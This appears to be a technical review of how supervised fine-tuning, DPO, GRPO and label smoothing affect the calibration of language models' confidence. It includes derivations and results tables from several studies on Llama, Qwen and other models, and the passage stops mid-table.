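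High confidence is justified on word matching itself, where a version that gets nearly every item right and gives its answers a probability of 0.98 is well calibrated. It becomes a problem when it carries over to harder questions. If the same version is right on 35% of MMLU questions and has an average confidence of 0.6, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The experiment tests how confidence generalises from one kind of question to another. Rafailov and colleagues named generalisation beyond the training data as an open question when they introduced DPO.

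The DPO loss may explain why DPO-Choice did more harm than DPO-Mixed, although the letter parts of their margins are similar. The strength of each DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. In DPO-Mixed, the format part can enlarge the margin quickly because every item rewards the same opening. If the probability of the bracket rises from 0.3 to 0.999 and that of "It's (" falls from 0.7 to 0.001, the format part alone reaches 7.8. The update to the letters then has 63% of its initial strength with $\beta = 0.1$, and only 4% with $\beta = 0.5$. DPO-Choice has no format part to enlarge the margin, so the letters have to supply all of it. This explanation is an inference from the loss, and its importance depends on the unreported value of $\beta$.

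The evidence from SFT-Format is weaker for a similar reason. The bracket is the right next token for every item, so the model can learn to predict it within a few steps. The SFT gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to one minus that token's probability, so once the bracket's probability reaches 0.99, the remaining steps hardly change the model. SFT-Format may therefore have preserved calibration partly because it trained the model less, rather than because training on format is harmless. In SFT-Choice, the correct letter varies between items, so the model probably takes longer to learn to predict it.

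DPO-Format is better evidence that format training is harmless. Its loss keeps falling as "It's (" becomes less likely, even when the bracket is almost certain, so training does not stop as early. Its accuracy on the toy task also shows that training changed the model considerably.

### Why DPO-Format got better at word matching

DPO-Format training raised Llama 7B's accuracy on the word-matching questions from 70.3% to 95.82%, removing about six in seven of its errors, even though the scheme was designed not to change which answer the model chose.

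The letter part of the DPO-Format margin may explain the accuracy gain. Because both responses in a pair name the right option, the loss can reward a higher probability for the right letter after a bracket. Even a small increase may be enough to correct many answers. If the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.34, their logits differ by only 0.13, so a slightly larger shift towards the right letter corrects the answer without making the model very confident. This would also explain how DPO-Format could improve accuracy on the toy task so much and still leave confidence on MMLU almost unchanged.

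This is also an inference from the loss, not a finding of He and colleagues. Another explanation is that format and choice share weights, so learning to open with a bracket could improve the choice of letter that follows even if the loss ignored that letter. The model may also have become more familiar with the wording of the questions, or lost a preference for one letter, similar to the preference Zheng and colleagues found in Llama 30B.

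Some simple changes to the training data could distinguish between these explanations. One could train on pairs in which both responses give the same wrong answer, such as "(B)" preferred to "It's (B)" when the answer is A. If training on the letter caused the improvement, accuracy should now fall, because the loss rewards B after the bracket. If accuracy rises as before, the improvement must come from the format or from exposure to the questions. One could also leave the letters out of the margin, so that the loss depends only on the two openings.

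Researchers could also check whether the letter part had a large effect without any new training. The letter part rewards a lower probability for the right answer after "It's (", so if its effect was large, the DPO-Format version should do noticeably worse when forced to begin with those words. Tests that supply only the bracket would miss this damage. The method of Nakkiran and colleagues, which groups sampled replies by meaning, would detect it only if the model still used the sentence format fairly often.

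### The same result with real question pairs

An earlier version of the paper by He et al. contains a related experiment with a larger model, Llama 13B. Its training data came from Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of questions asked on Quora. The model had to judge whether two questions were duplicates, such as "How could I fix my sleep schedule?" and "How can I change my sleep schedule?" The experiment used only SFT, again with LoRA, in Format, Choice and Mixed versions.

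He et al. varied the symbols to keep the model from memorising one pattern. The opening marker could be a round, square, curly or angle bracket or a vertical bar, and the labels could be capital letters, lowercase letters or numbers. The version trained on format therefore had to learn to open with a marker and a label in general, rather than with the single token "(".

The results on MMLU were the same as on the toy task. Without examples, the Format version had accuracy, ECE and confidence close to those of the base model with in-context examples, and it gave the bracket a higher probability. The Choice and Mixed versions were overconfident.

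The main result is considerably more credible because the pattern occurred in two sizes of Llama and with two quite different training tasks, one with two options per question and the other with four. But both models belong to a single family from early 2023, both experiments measured calibration on MMLU, and only the toy-task experiment used DPO.

The earlier experiment also showed that format and choice were not fully separate. Training on the bracket changed the probabilities of the letters, and training on the letters changed the probability of the bracket. He et al. conclude that the two token probabilities give only a rough decomposition of the model's uncertainty. The loss splits exactly into two parts, but both depend on the same weights. Likewise, the bracket cancels out of the DPO-Choice loss, but its probability can still change during training.

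### Training on choice or training on certainty

The right option is certain in every word-matching item. The word "harbour", for example, appears once in the list, so a perfect model would give its letter a probability of 1. The Choice schemes therefore train the model both to choose an option and to be certain of it, and either could cause the overconfidence on MMLU. If the cause is training for certainty, training on choices may be harmless as long as the training questions are as uncertain as the ones the model will face later.

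The Quora experiment only partly removes this problem. Whether two questions mean the same thing is sometimes debatable, so even a good model should be unsure about some pairs. But each pair has a single label, and if a model learns to predict most labels correctly, training still rewards high confidence on most pairs.

Separating the two possibilities requires training questions whose answers have known probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) uses such data to study how reinforcement learning affects predictions of random outcomes. Its synthetic dataset has 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category has its own probability of a "yes" answer, chosen at random between 0 and 1, and each question's answer is drawn with that probability. A calibrated model should learn each category's probability. The model in this experiment is only a table of adjustable numbers that outputs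 a probability from 0.01 to 0.99, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a language model's answer letters, but the data could easily be adapted.

Each word-matching question could, for example, begin with the name of one of several fictional sources. For one source, the named word would always be the right answer. For another, it would be right 70% of the time, and each of the other three options 10% of the time. A random draw would determine the label in each training item. The model would still have to find the word and choose a letter, but complete certainty would no longer be the best policy. For SFT-Choice, the average loss per item would be as follows, if the other three letters share the remaining probability equally:

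| Probability given to the named word | Loss if it is always right | Loss if it is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.72 |

The loss falls as the model becomes more certain in the middle column, but rises in the last column. An experiment could train one copy of Llama 7B on certain labels and another on uncertain ones, with the same prompts and number of steps, and compare them on MMLU. If both copies were overconfident, that would show that training on choices is harmful in itself, whereas overconfidence in only the first would point to the certainty of the labels.

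The uncertain sources should have several rates, because a model trained at a single rate, such as 0.7, could learn to give its preferred letter that probability every time. It might then look well calibrated on an MMLU subject where it is right about 70% of the time, and badly calibrated elsewhere. The comparison should also include DPO-Choice, with preferred answers drawn at the same rates. Its results could differ from those of SFT because the DPO loss sets no target for the probability itself.

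### Conflated or altered uncertainty

He et al. have described their conclusion in two ways. In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, they gave "the conflation of these two types of uncertainty" as one reason for the overconfidence of tuned models. In the abstract for a 2024 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they instead named their other candidate, "the alteration of their answer uncertainty".

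The 2024 wording fits the results better, because models became overconfident even when training did not mix the two kinds of uncertainty. DPO-Choice trains only the answer, with the format term cancelled out of its loss, yet it produced the worst overconfidence of the six schemes. SFT-Choice also produced overconfidence. The 2024 wording also agrees with the body of the preprint, which already attributes the miscalibration to the changed answer uncertainty.

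Conflation may still explain why ordinary tuning harms calibration. Ordinary training data teach format and answers together, so conflation would be why tuning changes the answer probabilities at all, and those changes would cause the harm.

Even the newer wording is slightly too broad, because changing the answer probabilities causes overconfidence only if confidence rises more than accuracy. DPO-Format changed many answers on the toy task, and format training in the Quora experiment changed letter probabilities, but the Format versions stayed close to calibrated on MMLU.

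### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the six schemes on a newer model. *Know When You're Wrong* reports the closest experiment, on Qwen3 4B Instruct. In its classification tasks, the preferred and rejected responses differ only in the answer label, so this part of the DPO training closely resembles DPO-Choice. The average ECE over all seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.117 after DPO, which seems to contradict the result for Llama 7B.

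The decrease came from higher accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its mean confidence. Assuming this holds for the four classification tasks, the figures before and after DPO are (in percentage points):

| Task | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 84.4 → 89.2 | 14.9 → 10.5 | 99.3 → 99.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.2 → 81.8 | 19.6 → 17.2 | 97.8 → 99.0 |
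| AG News | 85.6 → 89.5 | 13.2 → 10.1 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| HellaSwag | 79.6 → 89.4 | 18.2 → 10.0 | 97.8 → 99.4 |

Confidence was already extremely high and rose further on all four tasks, which fits what He et al. found for DPO-Choice. The ranking of answers also got worse, with AUROC averaged over all seven tasks falling from 0.806 to 0.785. But like the SFT result from the same experiment, this result does not show what would happen to a calibrated base model on unfamiliar questions. The experiment also never trains format alone.

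Overconfidence after DPO also occurs in models other than the Llama models from 2023. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured ECEs between 0.156 and 0.201 for DPO-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 2 7B and Mistral 7B on a mixture of multiple-choice benchmarks. They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a collapsed model favours it by far more than 70 to 30. Xiao et al. argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

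The six schemes suggest a limit to this explanation. DPO-Format also trains a strong preference for one response over another, but it did not make Llama 7B overconfident about MMLU answers. In this experiment, the collapse seems to have spread to the answer letters only when the two responses in a training pair gave different answers. Ordinary preference pairs usually differ in content as well as style, so the explanation could still be correct for released models. Xiao and colleagues did not train format and choice separately, so their results cannot show which of the two differences matters.

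## When supervised fine-tuning on answers harms calibration

In the SFT-Choice scheme, SFT on answer letters made Llama 7B overconfident on MMLU. In *Know When You're Wrong*, however, Xie, Liu and Yao used SFT on answers to cut the average ECE of Qwen3 4B Instruct from 0.163 to 0.034. Both experiments used cross-entropy, so the loss alone cannot explain why calibration worsened in one and improved in the other. The difference has to come from the training questions and how closely the test questions resemble them.

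### The confidence that labels teach

Suppose a model gives an answer the probability $p$, and the training labels name that answer with frequency $q$. The average loss and its slope are

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope of the loss is negative when $p < q$ and positive when $p > q$, so the loss is lowest at $p = q$.

If a question appears ten times in the training data, eight times with the label A and twice with the label B, fine-tuning moves the model's probability of A, $p$, towards 0.8. Each A label raises the logit of A in proportion to $1-p$, and each B label lowers it in proportion to $p$. At $p = 0.8$, the upward pushes total 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and the downward pushes total 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the probability doesn't change. At $p = 0.95$, the totals are 0.4 and 1.9, so the probability falls.

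If all ten labels are A, nothing pushes the logit down. The optimum is $p = 1$, which no finite logit can reach, so the logit keeps rising throughout training, but more and more slowly. If training adjusts the logits directly, reaching $p = 0.99$ takes roughly ten times as many steps as reaching 0.9, and reaching 0.999 takes roughly ten times as many again.

Few datasets repeat a question with different labels, but the confidence that minimises loss can still be below 1 when each question has one certain answer, because the model may not know it. Suppose a model favours one option on each of a hundred new questions, and that option matches the label on eighty of them. If the model can't tell from the questions which eighty it has right, it minimises its average loss by assigning a confidence of 0.8 to its favoured option on all hundred.

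Xie and colleagues use the same property of cross-entropy to argue that SFT promotes calibration, provided the training data are representative of the task. He and colleagues' word-matching questions, which a model can learn to answer almost perfectly, were not representative of MMLU. For SFT to teach confidence that suits later questions, the training questions should be about as hard for the model as the later ones. The model should not have memorised them, and they should not have been selected by whether it already answers them correctly.

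### Training on the tasks used for testing

Xie and colleagues' experiment nearly met these conditions. They tested the model on four classification tasks (BoolQ, CommonsenseQA, AG News and HellaSwag), GSM8K mathematics problems, and TriviaQA with and without retrieved documents. For classification, they measured confidence as the normalised probability of the chosen label. For the other tasks, they asked the model whether its written answer was correct and used the normalised probability of "Yes".

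They drew 35,000 examples from the training portions of these benchmarks and trained three copies of the model for 1,600 steps each:

- The SFT copy learned the right labels. For GSM8K and TriviaQA it learned from answers that the original model had written itself and got right.
- The GRPO copy wrote eight replies to each prompt and received a reward of 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO raises the probability of replies that score above the average of their group.
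- The DPO copy learned to prefer the SFT responses to randomly chosen wrong labels or, for GSM8K and TriviaQA, to an empty reply. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.05.

Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions raised its GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while fine-tuning it on the solutions that come with GSM8K lowered accuracy to 83.1%.

The averages over the seven tasks were:

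| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Only SFT made the model use the middle of the confidence scale. The next table shows the three least confident tenths of the BoolQ questions, with mean confidence first and accuracy in brackets:

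| Group | Original | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident tenth | 0.939 (55%) | 0.607 (58%) | 0.971 (60%) | 0.969 (58%) |
| Second tenth | 1.000 (65%) | 0.755 (75%) | 1.000 (72%) | 1.000 (76%) |
| Third tenth | 1.000 (73%) | 0.849 (84%) | 1.000 (78%) | 1.000 (92%) |

On HellaSwag, the SFT copy was even slightly underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.87 and an accuracy of 91%.

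GRPO and DPO lowered the ECE without producing such a spread. On the classification tasks, the improvement came only from higher accuracy. On TriviaQA without documents, DPO cut the ECE from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy fell slightly. The copy's mean confidence dropped from about 0.72 to 0.53, which happened to match its accuracy, but nearly all of its individual judgements were still close to 0 or 1.

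DPO also lowered the average AUROC, so calibration error and the ranking of answers did not improve together. Nearly all of the decrease comes from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks barely changed, from 0.812 to 0.811, although AUROC fell clearly on BoolQ and rose clearly on HellaSwag. This is rather weak evidence that DPO harms ranking in general.

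Graded confidence is useful because it lets a developer choose how often a model looks up documents. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents for a TriviaQA question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with lookups only from 25% to 31% for the original model, but from 2% to 84% for the SFT copy.

The original model had already been through reinforcement learning and the tests matched the training tasks, so the experiment shows only that SFT can correct a model's confidence on familiar tasks. Not all released models need this correction. GLM-4 9B, which Xie and colleagues tested without further training, had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.037 on three of the four classification tasks.

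### Direct answers and answers after reasoning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found a similar contrast between SFT and GRPO with much less data. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA or from OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the model labels a prompt as safe or unsafe. They held out OpenBookQA and XSTest, a second set of safe and unsafe prompts, for testing only. The table gives the ECE of the 4-billion-parameter model in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets:

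| Test | Before | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 21.0 (77.0) | 8.8 (79.1) | 17.0 (81.8) |
| OpenBookQA (held out) | 10.7 (88.4) | 4.8 (89.8) | 6.7 (92.8) |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.3 (74.1) | 5.3 (87.5) | 11.0 (89.0) |
| XSTest (held out) | 18.2 (80.9) | 8.3 (86.2) | 12.2 (87.8) |

Another difference is that the SFT models answered immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. As explained earlier, a probability measured after a single chain of reasoning leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the model would write.

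Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned replies per question from the models before fine-tuning. In between 95% and nearly 100% of these replies, the model gave its final answer a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer, the model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. The model evidently copies its final answer from the conclusion of the reasoning, whether or not that conclusion is right.

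Yaldiz and colleagues say GRPO failed because it had no well-calibrated replies to reinforce. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training loss from the effect of reasoning. A fairer comparison would have both models answer in the same way, or measure how often repeated attempts at a question agree.

Yaldiz and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO that trains the answer token with cross-entropy instead of the reward. If the model's answer is right, the target is that answer. If it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option. This lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE from 17.0 to 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA and from 11.0 to 7.1 on the moderation data. The new target is itself too high, however. For a model that is right with frequency $q$ on questions with $K$ options, the cross-entropy term is lowest at

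$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{K}$$

With two options and 80% accuracy, this is 0.9, so even perfect training on this term would leave the model overconfident by ten percentage points.

### Transfer to harder questions

A confidence that suits the training questions is too high for questions the model answers less accurately, unless the model lowers it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, provide figures that show how little it may do so. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on other datasets, including groups of MMLU subjects. The last column below adds accuracy and ECE to estimate mean confidence, as before:

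| Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Implied mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8 | 11.2 | 96.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.1 | 13.5 | 97.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.1 | 18.0 | 97.1 |
| MMLU business | 79.2 | 18.4 | 97.6 |
| MMLU history | 77.6 | 19.2 | 96.9 |
| MMLU psychology | 73.5 | 23.4 | 96.9 |

Accuracy was eleven points lower on psychology than on the training task, but confidence was no lower. Some of this overconfidence may come from the model's earlier tuning.

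The smallest model in Yaldiz and colleagues' study is a cleaner example, because SFT had first calibrated it well. On the moderation data, it was 83.7% accurate, with an ECE of 3.5 points. On XSTest, its accuracy fell to 76.0% and its ECE rose to 11.9 points. Calibration did not suffer when the held-out questions were easier than the training questions, as with OpenBookQA after training on CommonsenseQA. Going from word matching to MMLU is a much larger increase in difficulty than any of these.

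Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, also attribute the worse calibration on MMLU after instruction tuning to a difference between training and test data. They rely on a theorem that gives an upper bound on the error on new kinds of data. The bound is looser when a model's internal features depend more on one another, and earlier research found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. But a looser bound does not prove that the actual error is larger, so the theorem makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

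### Repeated passes over few examples

Training repeatedly on the same questions can harm calibration because the model memorises their answers. After several passes, a model might answer 99% of its training questions correctly but only 80% of new ones. Minimising the loss then pushes the model's confidence towards 0.99, which matches its accuracy on the training questions but is 19 percentage points too high for new ones. Accuracy on new questions may not change during these passes, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the problem.

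This would explain why calibration usually worsened from one epoch to the next in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. It would also help explain the good result of Xie and colleagues, whose SFT run made about one and a half passes through the data (1,600 steps with batches of 32, or 51,200 examples).

Repetition probably did not cause the overconfidence after SFT-Choice, because the training was so short. The certainty of the labels and the transfer to harder questions are more plausible causes. A small training set is not necessarily harmful, because the SFT models of Yaldiz and colleagues learned from just 500 examples.

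### Examples the model already knows

Wang and colleagues suspected that overconfidence comes from training on things the model already knows. They labelled each OpenBookQA training question as known or unknown, according to whether the model answered it correctly in repeated attempts. They then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones.

Calibration got worse on OpenBookQA and two other test sets as the share of known questions in the training data rose. When the model was trained only on known questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it was trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Its confidence also separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps, compared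 with 0.77 after training on known questions. Wang and colleagues found the same effect on calibration in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA add-on.

They explain this by how quickly a model learns familiar material, after which further training only raises its confidence. Cross-entropy suggests an additional reason, since it is lowest when the model's confidence in an answer matches how often the label agrees with that answer. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a pool of questions. Training on the whole pool teaches it a confidence of 0.8. Training only on the questions it knows teaches it a confidence of 1, because the label always agrees with its preferred answer, while training only on the others teaches it low confidence in its preferred answers, because the label hardly ever agrees. On this reading, some of the damage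 comes from selecting questions by whether the model gets them right, and a developer who keeps only examples that a model already gets right would cause the same damage.

Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the model in the table above was trained on OpenBookQA without such sorting and still had an ECE of 11.2 points on it. Repeated passes or its earlier tuning may be responsible. Deleting known examples does not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but worsened on OpenBookQA.

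### Longer replies

For free-text answers, much of the recent evidence concerns how well confidence ranks replies, which can change independently of calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, and compared twelve confidence measures before and after. It scored them by the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the replies improves when the least confident ones are discarded. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than discarding at random. Across 216 combinations of model, task and measure, the ratio fell in 112 (43 statistically significant) and rose in 104 (47 statistically significant). The study concludes that one cannot predict from the original model whether SFT will help or harm.

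The even split may be misleading. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the ratios for average token probability and average token entropy changed by almost the same amount in opposite directions. High entropy means low confidence, so the two ratios should normally improve or worsen together. We would expect this pattern if the study had treated high entropy as high confidence. Average token probability alone ranked replies better after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five exceptions were on GSM8K.

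The comparison with the original models also includes the effect of learning the task, because those models often did not reply in the required format. When *Confident in a Confidence Score* used the model after one epoch as the baseline instead, the ratio fell in 110 of 216 cases, but only two of those falls were significant. Learning the format may therefore explain much of the large changes.

In the study, average token probability rose from one epoch to the next for 51% to 68% of individual replies, often without any gain in quality. On the reading and mathematics tasks, confidence was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data. A model whose confidence depends on familiarity will be overconfident on difficult questions that look familiar.

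In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when SFT teaches a model to reason. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways: SFT on solutions written by a larger model, GRPO, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns from the larger model's token probabilities. They measured confidence by how strongly the next-token distribution favours a few tokens, so the results concern only ranking.

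A model's confidence before it starts reasoning should be higher for problems it can solve. Averaged over four benchmarks, the AUROC for distinguishing these problems from the rest was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after SFT, 0.320 after GRPO and 0.644 after distillation. The SFT model's confidence was more useful during reasoning. Abandoning uncertain attempts early cut its token use to 30% of the usual amount and raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 68.5% to 73.2% on the larger MATH500 benchmark.

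After SFT, the model's confidence at the end of its reasoning was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Taking the most common answer among all attempts gave an average accuracy of 59.8%, but counting only the most confident tenth of attempts lowered it to 54.4%. The same restriction raised the GRPO version's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%.

Li and colleagues' choice of training solutions may have contributed to the miscalibration. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer, so the SFT data contained no plausible arguments with wrong conclusions. For the final answer, this is the same as training on labels that are always right. Xie and colleagues, in contrast, included wrong attempts when they trained their model to judge its own answers.

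### Label smoothing

Developers can also make the labels less certain on purpose. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability away from the right token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary of $K$ tokens. The loss is then lowest at

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,q + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a large vocabulary, a model trained on labels that are always right learns a confidence of about 0.9 instead of 1. If the labels are right 80% of the time, it learns about 0.72 instead of 0.8. Smoothing should therefore help where ordinary SFT would make the model overconfident, but cause underconfidence where ordinary SFT would have calibrated it well.

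Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The ECE on MMLU, with five examples in the prompt, changed as follows:

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
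| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by at most about one point. Even without smoothing, the ECE of Llama 3 8B varied threefold depending on the choice of data, and Alpaca was again the most harmful dataset for both larger models.

The lower ceiling on confidence cannot explain the whole improvement. Gemma 2 2B had an implied mean confidence of 0.87 after ordinary SFT on Tulu 3. Cutting this by a tenth would give 0.79, but smoothing lowered it to at most about 0.55, close to the accuracy of 0.53. Huang and colleagues show that smoothing acts roughly like a penalty on the gaps between the highest logit and all the others, which would also shrink the lead of the model's top answer letter over the rest.

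Smoothing helped the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 much less. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, which leaves little to correct. Yet Gemma 2 2B is also small, has an even larger vocabulary, and was by far the most overconfident model in the table. They attribute its overconfidence to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its logits. This explanation is hard to accept, because a cap limits how far apart the logits can be and should make overconfidence less likely.

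Wang and colleagues applied smoothing only to examples whose loss was low enough to suggest that the model had already learned the answer. On OpenBookQA, the training task, this cut the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 11.2 to 2.5 points. On MMLU psychology, where the questions were harder and unfamiliar, it cut the ECE only from 23.4 to 14.8.

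## Why direct preference optimisation makes answers overconfident

SFT moves a model's confidence in an answer towards $q$, the fraction of labels that give that answer. When $q$ is instead the fraction of comparisons in which the answer is preferred, DPO moves the confidence towards a value that also depends on the reference model and on $\beta$. With the usual small $\beta$, this value is far more extreme than $q$.

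### The odds at the DPO optimum

Take one prompt with two competing answers, A and B, and suppose that raters prefer A in a fraction $q$ of comparisons. If $m$ is the preference margin of A over B, the average DPO loss is

$$L(m) = -q\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The slope is zero where $\sigma(\beta m) = q$, which means $m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The margin is the logarithm of the new odds minus the logarithm of the reference odds, so at the optimum

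$$\frac{p_\theta(\text{A})}{p_\theta(\text{B})} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{A})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{B})}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds in favour of A are 4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 10, and $4^{10}$ is 1,048,576. A model that began undecided should therefore end up favouring A by about a million to one. Even a model that initially favoured B by nine to one should end up favouring A by about 117,000 to one.

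Starting from even odds, the model's confidence in A at the optimum is:

| Raters who prefer A | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.999999 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Only $\beta = 1$ reproduces the raters' frequencies, and it does so only because the reference odds are even.

The DPO loss is a cross-entropy and therefore a proper loss, but it calibrates $\sigma(\beta m)$, the model's implied prediction of which answer a rater will choose. At the optimum this prediction is exactly 0.8, but the loss does not require the probability that the model writes A to be 0.8.

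The sharpening follows from the goal DPO shares with RLHF. Both methods reward a model for giving the response raters like best, not for matching how often raters prefer each response. That is reasonable for an assistant, but it makes the model's probabilities a poor guide to uncertainty. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small differences in preference rate have a large effect on the optimal margin when raters are nearly unanimous. Raising the rate from 0.99 to 0.999 widens the margin as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91.

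### Preference rates and correctness

The share of raters who prefer an answer can differ from the probability that it is correct. If 80% of raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the preferred answer is still certainly right. On a question about a common misconception, 80% might prefer the false answer. Raters may also choose a reply for its tone or length without knowing whether it is true.

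Suppose, however, that preference rates were a perfect guide to correctness. On each of a hundred questions, 80% of raters prefer the model's favoured answer, and that answer is right on eighty of the questions. The model's confidence should be 0.8, but at the DPO optimum, with $\beta = 0.1$ and an undecided reference model, it is above 0.99999. The model would be overconfident by 20 percentage points even though the raters' judgement was calibrated.

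### When every comparison agrees

If all raters prefer A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ and its slope is

$$L'(m) = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

This derivative is negative for every finite $m$, so a wider margin always lowers the loss and no finite optimum exists. This applies to the DPO-Choice training pairs, because the correct letter was always the preferred answer.

SFT on unanimous labels has no finite optimum either, but its gradient fades much sooner than DPO's. Suppose the two answers differ in a single token, the model starts from even odds, and training has widened the logit margin to 10, so that the odds are about 22,000 to one. Under SFT, the gradient on the right answer's logit has fallen to about a ten-thousandth of its initial size. Under DPO, it is still at 54% of its initial size with $\beta = 0.1$, and at 1.3% with $\beta = 0.5$.

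Unanimity is common in practice because many datasets record only one judgement per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a few ratings can all agree even when the true preference rate for A is 0.8. With three raters, the chance that all three choose A is 51%. They argue that RLHF is less affected because its separate reward model usually fits the data imperfectly, and so never assigns the infinite rewards that unanimous preferences imply. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

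A language model learns from many similar pairs at once. If a fifth of them go against the general trend and the model cannot predict which, the optimum is the same as for a pair in which one answer is preferred 80% of the time. That optimum is finite, though still extreme. The limit disappears once the model has memorised individual pairs, because each has a preference rate of 0 or 1.

Developers stop training long before the odds reach a million to one, so the final confidence depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on the optimum. But developers cannot tell from the loss when to stop. In the 80% example, a model that starts from even odds reaches a confidence of 0.8 when the margin is $\log 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has by then fallen only from 0.693 to 0.654, and its minimum is 0.500. A developer guided by the loss would therefore keep training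 past the calibrated point.

Held-out pairs do not solve this, because the loss on them is lowest at the same extreme odds. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop DPO, because it only loosely tracks the quality of the model's responses (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*). By contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration of base models partly by training being stopped at the lowest validation loss.

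### Where the rejected answer's probability goes

The DPO margin compares two answers, but confidence depends on how the model divides its probability among all of them. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out what happens when a training step pushes one answer down. For a single softmax, a step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer changes the logits by

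$$\Delta z_{\text{rejected}} = -\eta\,(1 - p_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \Delta z_k = \eta\,p_k \quad \text{for every other answer } k$$

The logit of every other answer rises in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest answer gains most. A deliberately large step, $\eta = 1$, makes this visible:

| | A | B | C | D (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
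| After | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

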